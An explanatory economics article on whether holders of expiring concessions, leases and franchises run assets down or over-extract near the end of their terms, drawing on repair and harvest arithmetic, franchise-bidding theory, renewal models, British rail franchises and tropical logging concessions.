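# How holders of expiring concessions, leases and franchises treat the asset near the end of the term

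## Why would the holder of an expiring right run the asset down?

An expiring right is a right to use or run an asset until a set date, such as a logging concession, farm lease, toll-road contract or restaurant franchise. Writers on property have long suspected that people with such rights look after the asset less well than an owner would. The best-known statement of this view is in Arthur Young's *Travels in France during the Years 1787, 1788, 1789*. On 30 July 1787, Young, an English writer on farming, was riding out of Ganges, in the south of France, when he passed steep mountainsides that the inhabitants had terraced and watered. He attributed their hard work to ownership. He wrote that a man with "the secure possession of a bleak rock" will turn it into a garden, but with "a nine years lease of a garden" he "will convert it into a desert". Two weeks later, among the tidy smallholdings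 of Béarn, he added that no peasant will attend to his pig's comfort if his own happiness depends on a nine-year lease.

Young had no figures, but he saw well-kept land, assumed that the people who worked it owned it, and thought it "a disgrace to common sense" to ask whether anything else explained its condition. Neither entry describes a leased garden that went to waste. Still, the reasoning behind his remark is sound under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic can identify.

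Some terms first. The person or firm with an expiring right is the holder, and the owner or public authority that granted it is the grantor. The return of the asset when the right ends is the handback. A concession is a fixed-term right that a public authority grants to extract a resource or run infrastructure: a city lets a private company run its water pipes and bill its residents for thirty years, after which the pipes go back to the city. Under a lease, a farmer rents a field for nine years and then returns it to the landowner. Under a franchise, a restaurateur pays a chain for the right to trade under its name for, say, twenty years. (Economists also speak of a franchise when a town gives one company the sole right to supply cable television, which is a concession in the sense just given.)

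Run-down means leaving the asset in worse condition at expiry than a permanent owner would. The equivalent for forests, oil fields and other resources is over-extraction, which means taking more of the resource, or taking it sooner, than a permanent owner would. Both definitions use a permanent owner as the benchmark, rather than the asset's condition when new, because assets such as pipes wear out no matter who holds them.

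### The repair

Suppose that a repair costs 100 and brings in 20 a year for ten years, through lower running costs or higher takings. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, and a discount rate of 5% a year allows for that. The value today of 20 a year for n years is then

20 × (1 − 1.05^−n) ÷ 0.05

A permanent owner collects all ten years of payments from the repair, worth 154, and so makes it. A holder with six years left collects six payments, worth 101.5, which is barely enough to justify making the repair. With five years left, the payments are worth 86.6, and the holder doesn't make it.

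| Years left on the right | Worth of the repair to the holder | Worth to whoever has the asset next | Does the holder repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154.4 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | 129.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| 6 | 101.5 | 52.9 | Yes, barely |
| 5 | 86.6 | 67.8 | No |
| 3 | 54.5 | 100.0 | No |
| 1 | 19.0 | 135.4 | No |

The total is about 154 in every row, and only the split changes. The right-hand share is the present value of the residual value, which is what the asset, or an improvement to it, is still worth when the right ends. The holder has no reason to count this share. By skipping the repair with five years left, the holder avoids a loss of 13.4, but the next user loses 67.8, so together they are 54.4 worse off.

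The five-year cut-off depends on the numbers chosen. At a discount rate of 10%, the same repair is still worth 123 to an owner, but the holder stops doing it with seven years left. The holder gives up more durable work even earlier. A job that costs 100 and yields 10 a year for twenty years is worth 125 to an owner at 5%, but a holder stops doing it with fourteen years left. A tenant on a nine-year lease would therefore not do that job even on the day he moved in, which may be closer to what Young meant than neglect in the final season. Work that pays for itself within months, such as greasing a bearing that would otherwise seize, is worth doing almost until the holder's last day. In theory, then, holders should neglect roofs, drains and water mains long before they neglect cleaning.

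Economists explain the difference between the owner and the holder by their planning horizons, the span of time over which each counts costs and benefits. The holder's horizon shortens by a year every year, while the owner's stays long.

Deferred maintenance is upkeep that someone puts off after it falls due, so that the cost comes later or lands on someone else. The cost usually grows in the meantime. The World Bank's *Inadequate Maintenance*, a guide page on contracts between governments and private operators, cites a review by the South African roads agency that puts the cost at six times that of preventive maintenance after a three-year delay and eighteen times after five years. These second-hand figures cover road maintenance in general, not expiring rights in particular. Taken at face value, they mean that an owner who puts off road maintenance is in effect borrowing at about 80% a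 year. If the holder of an expiring right puts the work off until after handback, someone else pays the higher cost.

Fixed-term contracts can still encourage good upkeep earlier in the term. A company that builds a road and must also maintain it for decades has good reason to build it well, and the World Bank counts this among the main attractions of such contracts. It says the weakness appears "towards the end of the contract".

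### The trees

The same logic applies to extraction, where the owner decides when to harvest. An owner leaves a stand of trees alone while its value grows faster than the discount rate. Suppose the stand is worth 1,000 today and will gain 8%, 7%, 6% and 4% in successive years. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner waits three years and fells trees worth 1,225, which has a present value of 1,058. The owner does not wait a fourth year because the 4% gain would be less than the discount rate.

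A holder whose licence ends this year can get 1,000 now or nothing, so the holder cuts now. With one more year on the licence, the holder would wait the year and then cut for 1,080. Either way, the holder fells the trees earlier than an owner would, and the growth the trees would still have put on is lost.

An owner who plans to replant also counts the delay to the next crop, and so fells somewhat earlier than the simple rule implies. The departing holder harvests too early. They will not see the next crop, so unless the contract requires replanting, they have no reason to do it and return the land bare.

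A quick harvest is no proof of over-extraction, however. If growth had already slowed to 4%, the owner would fell this year too.

### What else has to be true

These results depend on more than an end date. In both examples, the holder also receives nothing for what it leaves behind, and nobody makes it do the repair or spare the trees.

If the grantor or the next user paid the holder 86.6 at handback for the five years of life left in the repair, the holder's calculation would be the same as the owner's. Even a payment of about 17 would make this repair worthwhile for the holder, though a flat payment of that size would not be enough for every other repair. Alternatively, a grantor who could see the state of every pipe and impose a large enough penalty could insist on the work.

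In practice the two gaps tend to occur together, because it is hard to pay a fair price for a condition that nobody can measure. Water mains lie underground, and soil can lose fertility for years before the yield shows it. A grantor who does find neglect may still have little to threaten the holder with, because a penalty deters only up to the amount the holder stands to lose. The World Bank points out that a contractor with little of its own money in a project may prefer to walk away from the contract rather than pay for costly maintenance.

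*Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the hypothetical example of a private French company with a thirty-year contract to run a water system in Africa. If renewal is in doubt as the contract nears its end, the company has an incentive to strip the assets, or at least to neglect the pipes. If renewal looks certain, the danger is instead that service will suffer, because the company has less competition to fear. The post credits the underlying point to Oliver Williamson, an American economist who made it in a dispute over how governments should deal with monopolies.

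### Williamson on franchise bidding

The dispute was about natural monopolies, services such as water or cable television that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Around 1970 Harold Demsetz, George Stigler and Richard Posner, economists and lawyers of the Chicago school, proposed that instead of regulating a monopoly's prices, governments should auction the monopoly to the company that offered customers the best terms. The auction could be repeated every few years, so companies would compete for the right to serve the market.

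Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, tried to distinguish the circumstances in which bidding works fairly well from those in which some form of regulation is unavoidable. He thought cable television, as it then stood, was a poor candidate for bidding alone. A long contract gives the company a reason to invest in durable plant, but it can't cover everything that may happen during its term. Short contracts are easier to adapt, but they bring the next auction closer, and with it the question of what happens to the plant.

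*Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) briefly restates his objections about plant. Equipment is hard to transfer from one company to another, and the skill of the people who run it is harder still, so the incumbent enters each new auction with an advantage. Even when equipment can be transferred, outsiders cannot tell how much the company really invested in it. The company can distort its accounts, buy from its own supply business, or take kickbacks from another supplier. Depreciation is open to argument, and accounts do not record whether an engineer chose well ten years ago. A company that expects to lose its plant at the wrong price will invest less in it.

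Paying the departing company what the equipment cost, less depreciation, gives it no reason to maintain the equipment, because the payment is the same for a pump it oiled every month as for one it never touched. This problem arises only with equipment that will outlast the term and that the company cannot take away and use elsewhere.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, returned to the argument in a chapter with one case study, the award of a cable franchise in Oakland, California. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises*, a paper on how governments auction such rights, reports the book's claim that the holder will skimp on maintenance if nobody can observe the condition of the assets. The claim depends on that condition and on Williamson's assumption that people have limited foresight and will take advantage of one another when they can.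 He conceded that this picture of human nature is "stark and rather jaundiced". A water company with bids pending in ten other cities may maintain its pipes to protect its reputation, and the Oakland case study can't show how common such companies are.

### Laffont and Tirole on assets that a rival may inherit

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled part of this argument mathematically. The published version is Laffont and Tirole (1988), and the 1987 working paper sets out the steps.

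The model has two periods. In the first, one company runs the service and chooses how much to invest. Investing an amount i costs i²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. In the second period, the regulator either keeps the company or replaces it with a rival. If the company stays, its earlier investment lowers its costs by a × i, where a measures how productive the investment is. If the rival takes over, that investment lowers the rival's costs by k × a × i, where k is the share of the benefit that passes to the rival. This share is 1 for a water main that works equally well for anyone and 0 for a routine that only the old company's staff can follow. The regulator sees the company's total costs but cannot tell how much of them was investment.

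Write p for the chance that the rival takes over, and d for the discount factor, which converts second-period money into first-period money. The right amount of investment for society counts the benefit whoever ends up running the service:

i = d × a × [(1 − p) + k × p]

The company counts only the future in which it stays. If it keeps the same share of any cost saving in both periods, it chooses

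i = d × a × (1 − p)

The shortfall is d × a × k × p. It grows with the chance of losing the service and with the share of the benefit that a rival would inherit. If the investment is fully transferable and the ideal amount is 100, a company with a 90% chance of staying invests 90, and one with a 10% chance invests 10. Where the right ends with no possibility of a further term, p is 1 and the company invests nothing, which is a starker version of the repair example.

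When k is 0, there is no shortfall. The company still invests less as its chance of leaving rises, but it is right to do so because the investment would be useless to anyone else.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that when a company's investment is transferable to a rival but the regulator cannot see it, the regulator should favour the incumbent in the second auction, sometimes keeping it even when a rival would be cheaper. The first contract should also reimburse more of the company's costs than the second, so that the company bears less of the cost of investing. But replacing the incumbent does the most good when its assets pass easily to a rival, which is also when the auction needs to favour the incumbent. This left Laffont and Tirole "somewhat pessimistic" about replacing suppliers in monopolies that need heavy investment.

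The model is theoretical, with no data on any franchise, and it leaves out much of what worried Williamson. It assumes a regulator who can foresee every contingency and bind future administrations to the rules. It also excludes making the departing company's pay depend on its successor's costs, which seems a natural remedy because high costs would be a sign of neglected plant. Laffont and Tirole give practical reasons for this exclusion. The company might have to pay a penalty five or ten years after it had left, and the successor and the regulator would both have a motive to doctor the figures to make it pay. So even when the new operator knows the state of the pipes after handback, that knowledge may be of little use against the old one.

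### Run-down and sensible wind-down

A fall in spending in the last years of a term does not prove that the holder is running the asset down. Suppose that a city will demolish a bus depot in five years, on the day the operator's contract ends. The roof needs the same repair as before, which costs 100 and brings a benefit of 20 a year, but now the benefit stops with the demolition. The repair is worth 86.6 to the operator, and would be worth the same to the city if the city ran the depot itself. Because that is less than the repair costs, an operator who lets the roof leak is winding the depot down sensibly. If the city meant to use the depot for another thirty years, an operator who skipped the repair would be running the depot down, but its accounts would look identical.

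The depot is an example of Laffont and Tirole's case where k equals 0. When an asset will have no value to the next holder, the current holder spends the right amount on it, and that amount declines towards zero. Often, though, a successor will value part of the asset. It may want the land and the buildings but plan to replace the machines, so it makes sense to maintain the buildings and let the machines wear out.

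To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what a permanent owner would have done. This requires data on condition or spending by the number of years remaining, compared with the same data for a similar asset held with no end date. A decline in upkeep is evidence of run-down if it occurs only where the right is running out and the asset still has useful life left. If upkeep declines in the same way on both assets, the cause is something other than the expiring right.

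Within a single thirty-year contract, the pipes age as the remaining term shortens, so a worsening record near the end could come from either ageing or the approaching expiry. Only a comparison with pipes of the same age, under an owner who is not about to leave, can separate the two effects. The usual comparison is with a publicly run system, which can be a poor benchmark. According to the World Bank, governments often neglect maintenance themselves because politicians prefer to spend on new assets, and a regional review of the Pacific described the habit there as build, neglect, rebuild. A holder could therefore maintain an asset as well as a neglectful government does and still fall well short of what a careful owner would do.

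An asset's condition is a better measure of upkeep than maintenance spending is, though spending data are easier to get. A maintenance budget can shrink because the holder has become more efficient, or grow because years of neglect have made repairs necessary. Spending figures also come from company accounts, which Williamson distrusted. Measurements of pipe leakage, road roughness and soil nutrients are harder to manipulate.

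The theory also makes more specific predictions than a general decline in upkeep. The holder's spending should fall below an owner's earliest on the longest-lived work, and hardly at all on repairs that pay back within a year. The gap should also be small for equipment that the holder can take away. If a holder unexpectedly wins a new term, upkeep should recover. This pattern would be much harder to explain by age or thrift than a mere drop in spending in the final years. A study that found it would still have to check how the grantor chose the end dates, because an authority that already plans to scrap an asset has good reason to let the contract end at the same time.

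## When does the prospect of renewal protect the asset?

With five years left, the holder in the repair example gets only 86.6 from a job that costs 100, and the other 67.8 goes to the next user. If the holder may itself be that next user, it has a reason to count some of this money. Write p for the chance of a new term lasting at least another five years. The repair then pays if

86.6 + p × 67.8 ≥ 100

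which holds once p reaches about 20%.

As the end of the term approaches, a holder needs a higher chance of renewal to justify the repair, because more of the benefit falls in the next term. It needs a 46% chance with three years left and 60% with one year left. A holder that puts its chance at 50% will make the repair with three years left, but not with two.

The incentive described so far works even if the grantor never notices the repair. It becomes much stronger under conditional renewal, where the grantor offers a new term only to a holder that has met a stated standard. Suppose that the new term is worth 200 to the holder in today's money, apart from this repair, and that the grantor refuses it to anyone who has skipped the repair. A holder that skips it then gives up its chance of 267.8 instead of 67.8, so a 5% chance of renewal is enough to make the repair worthwhile.

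### A harvester who must leave enough behind

*Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights* (Costello and Kaffine, 2008) applied this idea to fisheries, forests and other renewable resources. In its model, a harvester has exclusive use of a stock for a fixed number of years and may take as much as it likes. The regulator announces at the outset how much stock must remain at the end of the term. If less remains, the right ends. Otherwise, the harvester has a known probability of winning another term of the same length, with the same renewal offer.

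A harvester loses renewal whether the stock falls short of the target by a little or a lot, so the only sensible plans are to meet the target in every term or to ignore it and take whatever is most profitable before the first term ends. If the regulator sets the target at the stock that a permanent owner would leave, a harvester who wants renewal will harvest exactly as the owner would.

When profit is proportional to the catch, the two plans are identical until the last year of the term. In that year, the harvester who does not want renewal takes the standing stock as well as the year's growth. Write S for the value of the standing stock, g for the yearly profit from harvesting only the growth, d for the discount factor, n for the length of the term in years and q for the chance of renewal. Costello and Kaffine's comparison of profits then reduces to this: the harvester leaves the stock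 alone if

S ≤ q × d × g × (1 − d^n) ÷ [(1 − d) × (1 − q × d^n)]

The right-hand side is the expected value of all the later terms. It grows with the chance of renewal and the length of each term, while the temptation on the left stays the same. In this model, longer terms therefore make good conduct more likely, and a grantor who can't promise renewal with much certainty can partly compensate by offering them.

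The ratio of g to S also matters, because a stock that grows slowly yields little each year compared with what the harvester could get by selling all of it at once. Costello and Kaffine illustrated this with the spiny lobster and abalone fisheries of the Vizcaíno region of Baja California, Mexico, where 26 cooperatives hold twenty-year concessions that cover both species. Using a discount rate of about 3%, they estimated how likely renewal would have to be for a cooperative to look after each stock.

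| | Spiny lobster | Abalone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum yearly growth rate of the stock | 34% | 6% |
| Chance of renewal needed with a 20-year term | 31% | 82% |
| Chance above which a term of any length works | 87% | 99% |
| Chance below which no length of term works | 17% | 68% |

At a discount rate of about 5%, the chance needed for abalone under a twenty-year term rises to 96%.

Lobster yields have stayed high, and the lobster fishery passed a sustainability certification in 2004, while legal abalone catches have fallen. The same cooperatives fish both species on the same terms, so the difference can't be due to the people or the contract. But poaching or a change in the sea could harm one species and spare the other. The model predicts careful fishing until the final year and then a collapse, whereas the abalone catch declined over a long period. Costello and Kaffine had no measure of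 how likely the cooperatives thought renewal was, and they call the match only "loosely consistent".

In their model, a grantor can also set too strict a target. A target above the level an owner would choose makes good conduct less profitable but leaves the profit from stripping the stock unchanged. A harvester who was undecided between the two will then strip it, so a regulator who wants extra fish in the sea for conservation may end up with fewer. Lowering the target can persuade such a harvester to meet it, though if renewal is less than certain, the harvester will take more than an owner would.

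### Why a longer term can weaken the incentive

Costello and Kaffine's harvester has the stock to itself, so overfishing early in the term would hurt only its own later catches. *Limited-tenure concessions for collective goods* (Quérou, Tomini and Costello, 2022) covers holders who affect one another, such as fishing communities whose fish swim into the next community's waters, or landowners who draw on connected groundwater. Such a holder bears only part of the harm from taking too much, so it has a reason to overuse the resource from the first day.

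In the simplest version of their model, several holders contribute to something they all use. A holder who contributes fully gets a payoff of c in each period. One who contributes less while the others do their part gets a larger payoff, D. The regulator lets this defector stay until the end of its term of T periods and then excludes it for good. With a discount factor of d, the two courses are worth

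complying for ever: c ÷ (1 − d)

defecting until the term ends: D × (1 − d^(T+1)) ÷ (1 − d)

Complying is worth more when

d^(T+1) > (D − c) ÷ D

The right-hand side is the share of the defection payoff that a holder gives up each period by complying. The left-hand side shrinks as the term lengthens.

Suppose that complying pays 60, defecting pays 100 and the discount factor is 0.95, which is close to the 5% rate used earlier. The holder gives up 40% of what it could get, so the left-hand side must exceed 0.4. Complying for ever is worth 1,200. With a term of 16 periods, defecting is worth 1,164 and the holder complies. With a term of 17, defecting is worth 1,206 and the holder defects. (The formula counts T + 1 payoffs in a term of T periods. Counting exactly T would move the limit up by one, to 17.)

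The term can be longer when the holder has less to gain by not complying. The limit would be 30 periods if complying paid 80 instead of 60, and 8 periods if it paid only 40.

This seems to contradict Costello and Kaffine, who found that longer terms help. The results differ because the holder gains from bad conduct at different times. In Costello and Kaffine's model, the harvester gains only once, by stripping the stock in the last year, and a longer term makes renewal more valuable. In the model of Quérou and colleagues, the holder gains in every period, so a longer term gives it more time to profit and delays the loss of the right. In both models, if no fish cross the boundaries, a holder who is certain of renewal for good conduct has no reason to overfish, whatever the length of the term.

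Most real assets probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A water company that neglects a pump will soon suffer breakdowns, as in the first case. If it lets sewage leak into a river that a town downstream drinks from, it saves money every year while the town bears the harm, as in the second.

Quérou and colleagues then built a fuller model in which each holder has a patch of sea, the stock grows, and some fish move between patches. A holder who defects does best by overfishing for most of the term and taking everything in the final period, or by stripping the patch every period if the stock grows slowly. The prospect of renewal protects the stock if most fish stay in the patch where they grew up, and may fail if most of them leave. But it always fails if the term is long enough, even if the regulator has some chance, short of certainty, of catching a defector and ending the right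 early.

Very short terms would give the strongest incentive, but the regulator would have to assess every holder and decide on its renewal each year, which is little different from ordinary regulation. If the regulator checks at random during a term and always checks at the end, its expected costs fall as the term lengthens. The cheapest arrangement is therefore the longest term under which every holder still complies. In the example with payoffs of 60 and 100, that term is 16 periods. To find that limit, the regulator would have to know the payoffs, which holders have good reason to hide.

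Penalties could in principle also protect the asset, but Quérou and colleagues point out that a holder with little money may be unable to pay them. Refusing renewal takes away future income instead, so it can still deter the poorly financed contractors that worried the World Bank.

### British train operators

Both models assume a clear standard that the holder either meets or misses. Many grantors decide on a general impression instead, and may remember the last two years of a ten-year term better than the first eight. A holder who hopes for renewal would then do best to save its effort for the end, increasing upkeep and investment as expiry approaches instead of running the asset down.

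The privatisation of British passenger railways in the 1990s let economists look for this. The government divided the services among 25 operators, mostly on seven-year franchises and some for up to fifteen. Trains last thirty years or more, so an operator that bought its own might have to sell them cheaply to a successor that knew nobody else could use them. To reduce this risk, the government set up three leasing companies to own the trains and rent them to the operators. Orders for new trains still collapsed, and many people blamed the short franchises.

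Affuso and Newbery (2000), in *Investment, Reprocurement and Franchise Contract Length in the British Railway Industry*, gathered data on all 25 train operators from the start of each franchise until February 2000, which was about three years per operator, or 72 to 74 observations in total. They measured how much each operator spent on new trains beyond what its franchise required, using the date of each order. They expected operators with longer franchises to order more.

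The study found that operators with shorter franchises ordered more discretionary investment. Each extra year of franchise length went with £1.9 million to £6.6 million less of it a year, depending on which other factors were controlled for, against an average of only £3.7 million. In the preferred version of the analysis, which adjusts for the operator's size, an extra year went with about 4p less per train mile, against an average of 20p. The link between franchise length and investment was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the six versions, and only at the weaker 10% level in the other four.

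Affuso and Newbery suggest that operators facing an early re-tender ordered trains to impress the regulator, who had publicly threatened to fine operators that invested poorly and to take away their franchises. New trains might also deter rival bidders, and they carried little risk for an operator because the leasing company owned them. Operators owned by bus companies invested more than the others, and Affuso and Newbery think these firms may have felt surer of winning the next auction.

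This is a reasonable account of why an operator might invest near the end of a term, but no operator in the data was near the end. The shortest time remaining was 927 days, or about two and a half years. The study compares short franchises with long ones, mostly in their early years. It includes one direct estimate of the effect of the time remaining, but the published figures look like a misprint because they imply a very large and precise effect that the table does not mark as significant.

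A simpler explanation may be that longer franchises were more likely than seven-year ones to come with obligations to buy trains. An operator with a long franchise may have ordered all the trains it needed under its contract, so its discretionary spending would be low even if its total spending was high. Affuso and Newbery allowed for promised investment in their calculations, but they had too few observations to separate the two effects with much confidence. A few large orders also dominate the data, and the biggest figure, £120 million, accounts for roughly two-fifths of all the discretionary spending.

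Affuso and Newbery (2002), in *The Impact of Structural and Contractual Arrangements on a Vertically Separated Railway*, concluded that competition for franchises can give operators strong incentives to perform well and to invest. They describe the article as an initial investigation, and it adds little independent support because it also relies on panel data on the passenger franchisees.

The rail study is evidence against the claim that short franchises necessarily discourage investment. At the time, the rail authority was planning franchises of fifteen to twenty years to remedy the lack of new trains, and the study gave little reason to expect that this would work. The study does not show that the hope of renewal stops operators from running down the asset, because it measured orders for new trains and had no data on how well operators maintained the old ones.

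### When renewal gives no protection

A holder who cares little about the future will not give up much today to win a new term. In the example with payoffs of 60 and 100, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the longest workable term from 16 periods to 7. A company close to bankruptcy may discount the future far more steeply, and one that already plans to leave the business has no use for a new term.

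The holder must also believe that good conduct will be rewarded. If compliance brings renewal only with probability f, the condition in the same example becomes

f × d^(T+1) > 0.4

With a ten-period term and a discount factor of 0.95, the holder complies only if it puts the chance of renewal at 70% or more. When renewal is impossible, no length of term will make the holder comply.

Expecting leniency similarly weakens a holder's incentive to look after the asset. A grantor may threaten to replace a bad holder and then find that a replacement is costly or that no one else has bid. If the holder in the ten-period example expects the grantor to forgive it about half the time, it will defect. With a term of 16 periods, where the incentive is already weak, a 7% chance of forgiveness is enough to make it defect. The incumbent advantages that Williamson describes weaken the threat, because a company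 that is harder to replace has less reason to fear it.

If renewal is certain whatever the holder does, the holder in the repair example would make every repair an owner would, because it would collect all the savings. But it would have no more reason than a permanent owner to spare its neighbours' fish or treat its customers well, which was the concern about assured renewal in the Marginal Revolution post.

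Grantors can also decide to end the franchise system itself. According to The Asset, a financial news outlet, British legislation of 2024 is intended to replace the private passenger franchises with public ownership. An operator that had invested in the hope of another term could lose its franchise however good its record was. A holder that sees such a change coming will act as though renewal were impossible, possibly years before the law is passed.

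Even a believable promise of renewal protects only the parts of the asset that the grantor checks. New trains are easy to see and announce. If a rail regulator judges operators by their orders, they will order trains, perhaps ones the service doesn't need, while wear that no one inspects continues as before. A water company that wants a new contract could likewise repaint its pumping stations and leave the mains to corrode. Costello and Kaffine's model avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator can measure the stock itself. Scientists do survey fish stocks every year in many well-run fisheries, but few cities know as much about the condition of their pipes.

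## Do short logging concessions cause over-cutting and deforestation?

In Costello and Kaffine's model, a harvester has most to gain from stripping a slow-growing stock, and tropical hardwoods grow very slowly. The economists Robert Repetto and Malcolm Gillis had already applied similar reasoning to forests in *Public Policies and the Misuse of Forest Resources* (1988), which blamed government policy for much of the destructive logging in developing countries. As Othman and Abdul Ghani (2003) summarise the argument in *Responses of Timber Concessionaires to Selected Policy Instruments*, short and insecure concessions give loggers little reason to limit damage to the trees they leave behind, or to care what the forest will be worth in the long run. Repetto and Gillis thought that low timber charges, which hardly varied between species and applied only to the logs removed, further weakened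 their incentive to protect the forest.

The World Bank later argued for longer concessions in its assessments of the forest sector. But about fifteen years after the book appeared, Othman and Abdul Ghani wrote that there was still "virtually no empirical evidence" on which parts of a concession agreement most affect what loggers do.

In natural tropical forest, loggers usually fell only the large trees of species that sell, and the medium-sized trees they leave become the next crop. Vines tie the crowns together, so a falling tree often pulls down its neighbours, and machines break others while hauling the logs out. Crews can save many of these trees by cutting the vines first and controlling the direction of each fall, but that takes time, and the trees they save bring in money only at the next harvest.

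### Concession lengths and cutting cycles

The cutting cycle is the time between one harvest and the next on the same piece of forest. A holder collects the second crop only if its logging right lasts longer than the cycle or it wins a new right. The table compares the length of the right with the length of the cycle. The figures come from Othman and Abdul Ghani for Malaysia; *Overlapping extractive land use rights increases deforestation and forest degradation* (Liu, Roopsind and Sohngen, 2024) for Guyana; and *Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC Certification Reduce Deforestation in the Congo Basin?* (Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues, 2019) for central Africa.

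| Place | Right | Length of the right | Cutting cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peninsular Malaysia | Harvesting licence | 1 year | 25–35 years |
| Guyana | State Forest Permit | 2 years | About 60 years after a maximum cut |
| Guyana | Timber Sales Agreement | 25 years | About 60 years after a maximum cut |
| Congo Basin | Concession | Up to 100 years | 25–30 years |

Guyana's cycle follows from its harvest limits. A company may take an average of 0.33 cubic metres of timber per hectare a year and no more than 20 cubic metres in any one harvest, so after taking the maximum it has to wait about 60 years. Even Guyana's long agreements, at 25 years, end well before that. Of the rights in the table, only the longest Congo Basin concessions last long enough for a second harvest.

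A longer term may change less than this suggests, though. Suppose a little extra care today saves a young tree that will be worth 100 at the next harvest. At a 5% discount rate, saving it is worth 18 today if the harvest is 35 years away, and 4 if it is 65 years away. At 10%, the figures are 3.6 and 0.2. Even a permanent owner who cared only about timber would spend no more than that to save the tree. Extending a concession can at best make the holder as careful as such an owner, who may not be very careful when the next harvest is so far away.

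In Brazil's forest concessions, logging can be lawful and profitable without being sustainable. *Current timber production in Brazilian forest concessions can only be maintained* (2024), from the French research organisation CIRAD, describes how Plinio Sist and colleagues tested 27 combinations of logging intensity, cutting cycle and share of species that can be sold. Loggers now take about 20 cubic metres per hectare every 35 years, and the market buys barely a fifth of the tree species. If Brazil extended this system to all 35 million hectares of potential concessions, the concessions could meet 91% of the demand for Amazonian timber for 35 years, after which output would decline every year.

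Only one of the 27 scenarios was sustainable. It halved the cut to 10 cubic metres, lengthened the cycle to 65 years and assumed that 90% of the timber species could be sold. It met at most 31% of demand. Under that scenario, a holder would need a concession of more than 65 years to reach a second harvest. But short concessions do not cause the decline under the present rules, because a permanent owner who logged at the same rate would deplete the forest just as fast.

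### Tree counts in Terengganu

Othman and Abdul Ghani tested the effect of concession length in the southern district of Terengganu, a state on the east coast of Peninsular Malaysia. Some loggers had long-term concessions, while others applied for one block of forest at a time, with no assurance of getting another. The blocks, called compartments, averaged 306 hectares. Foresters counted the trees in each compartment before logging and again two to five years afterwards. No other district in the country had detailed enough counts, and only 18 of this district's 40 compartments had complete files.

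The analysis of felling has 34 observations, two for each of 17 compartments. One covers dipterocarps, the family that includes many of the most valuable timber trees, and the other covers all other trees. Othman and Abdul Ghani controlled for factors including the number of trees large enough to cut, the fee the holder had paid in advance, the length of secondary road and the duration of the work.

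Long-term holders felled about 38% fewer trees per hectare than short-term holders would have in a similar compartment (a coefficient of −0.47 in a logarithmic equation). The result was significant at the 1% level. An unweighted version of the analysis gave a reduction of 79% (a coefficient of −1.55). Because the two estimates differ so much despite using the same 34 observations, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

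Long-term holders hardly differed from the others in damage to the trees left behind, based on 30 observations from 15 compartments. The coefficient was −0.02, or −0.12 in the simpler version, and neither was statistically significant.

The data might have hidden a real difference, because the foresters had not recorded how many of the remaining trees were damaged. Othman and Abdul Ghani estimated it from the trees below the size limit for felling. If n of these trees stood in the compartment before logging and s were still standing afterwards, they calculated damage as

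damage = n − s + f × s

where f is the share of standing trees that they assumed to be damaged. They took this share from earlier research and set it at 42% to 60%, depending on the size of the tree. With this formula, each extra tree that survives lowers the damage figure by only 0.4 to 0.58 of a tree. Care that left the surviving trees with fewer broken branches would not register at all, because f is the same for every holder.

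The damage analysis also compares holders who felled the same number of trees. In these compartments, 1% more felling went with about 0.7% more damage, so felling 38% fewer trees would by itself reduce damage by roughly a quarter. Part of that reduction would be lost, because damage was also higher where more trees were left standing and could be hit. The analysis therefore found that long-term holders were no more careful per tree felled, but they may still have done less damage overall.

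Long-term concession holders may have been no more careful than short-term ones for several reasons. All holders worked under a one-year licence for each compartment, which forestry officials described as a means of control. Othman and Abdul Ghani add that holders free to set their own pace would tend to log the whole concession early, since early income is worth more. Most holders also hired contractors to do the felling, and the contractors paid their crews by the volume of timber they brought out. Even if a company was planning decades ahead, the crews were concerned with their current wages. They also had little reason to fear punishment, because none of the closing reports that the researchers checked recorded a penalty for damage to the remaining trees.

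It is also unclear whether the long-term holders felled fewer trees in order to save them for later. The trees were above the legal size limit and foresters had marked them for felling, so taking them was not legally over-cutting. Othman and Abdul Ghani believe that the holders were keeping a reserve for the next cycle, but they also describe timber companies with their own mills that suffered from poor equipment, inexperienced managers and too many staff. If the long-term holders were companies of this kind, they may have just been worse at extracting timber.

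The report's summary says that giving compartments to long-term holders "can increase timber productivity", and its conclusion attributes the gain to companies that own a processing mill. But in the harvest analysis, long-term holders cut fewer trees, and no variable records mill ownership. A company with a mill might get more usable wood out of each tree, but the analysis can't show this because it only counts trees.

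### Simulated loggers

Because there are so few records of what loggers do, other economists have used simulations. *Promoting better logging practices in tropical forests* (Boscolo and Vincent, 1997) combines a model of forest growth with a model of a profit-seeking logger who chooses a logging technology and decides whether to respect the size limits for felling. In one version, the logger returns to the same stand every few decades, while in the other, the logger moves to a new stand of virgin forest each year.

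In the simulations, longer concessions did not reduce damage by themselves, according to Othman and Abdul Ghani. Boscolo and Vincent concluded that very short terms, with renewal tied to performance an inspector can observe, might secure compliance better than performance bonds. A logger who moves to new forest every year has something valuable to lose at each renewal, whereas the second crop on the old site is decades away. Quérou and colleagues likewise found that a shorter term can strengthen the threat of non-renewal.

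Walker and Smith (1993) reached a less hopeful conclusion with a simpler optimal-stopping model. Short renewable terms failed to secure compliance when the logger's discount rate was high, because a new licence was then worth too little to the logger to justify complying.

The two results are compatible if the loggers differ in how much they value future income. Both cast doubt on the idea that a longer concession is enough, and neither supports short licences that the grantor renews without checking or does not renew at all. But the models assume that loggers maximise profit, and real loggers may be less calculating or have reasons to comply that the models leave out.

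### Two-year permits and 25-year agreements in Guyana

Researchers have used satellite images, which cover far more forest than tree counts do, to compare land inside and outside concessions. Most of these comparisons cover deforestation, the conversion of forest to another use. Some also cover degradation, a temporary disturbance such as selective logging or fire, from which the forest can recover.

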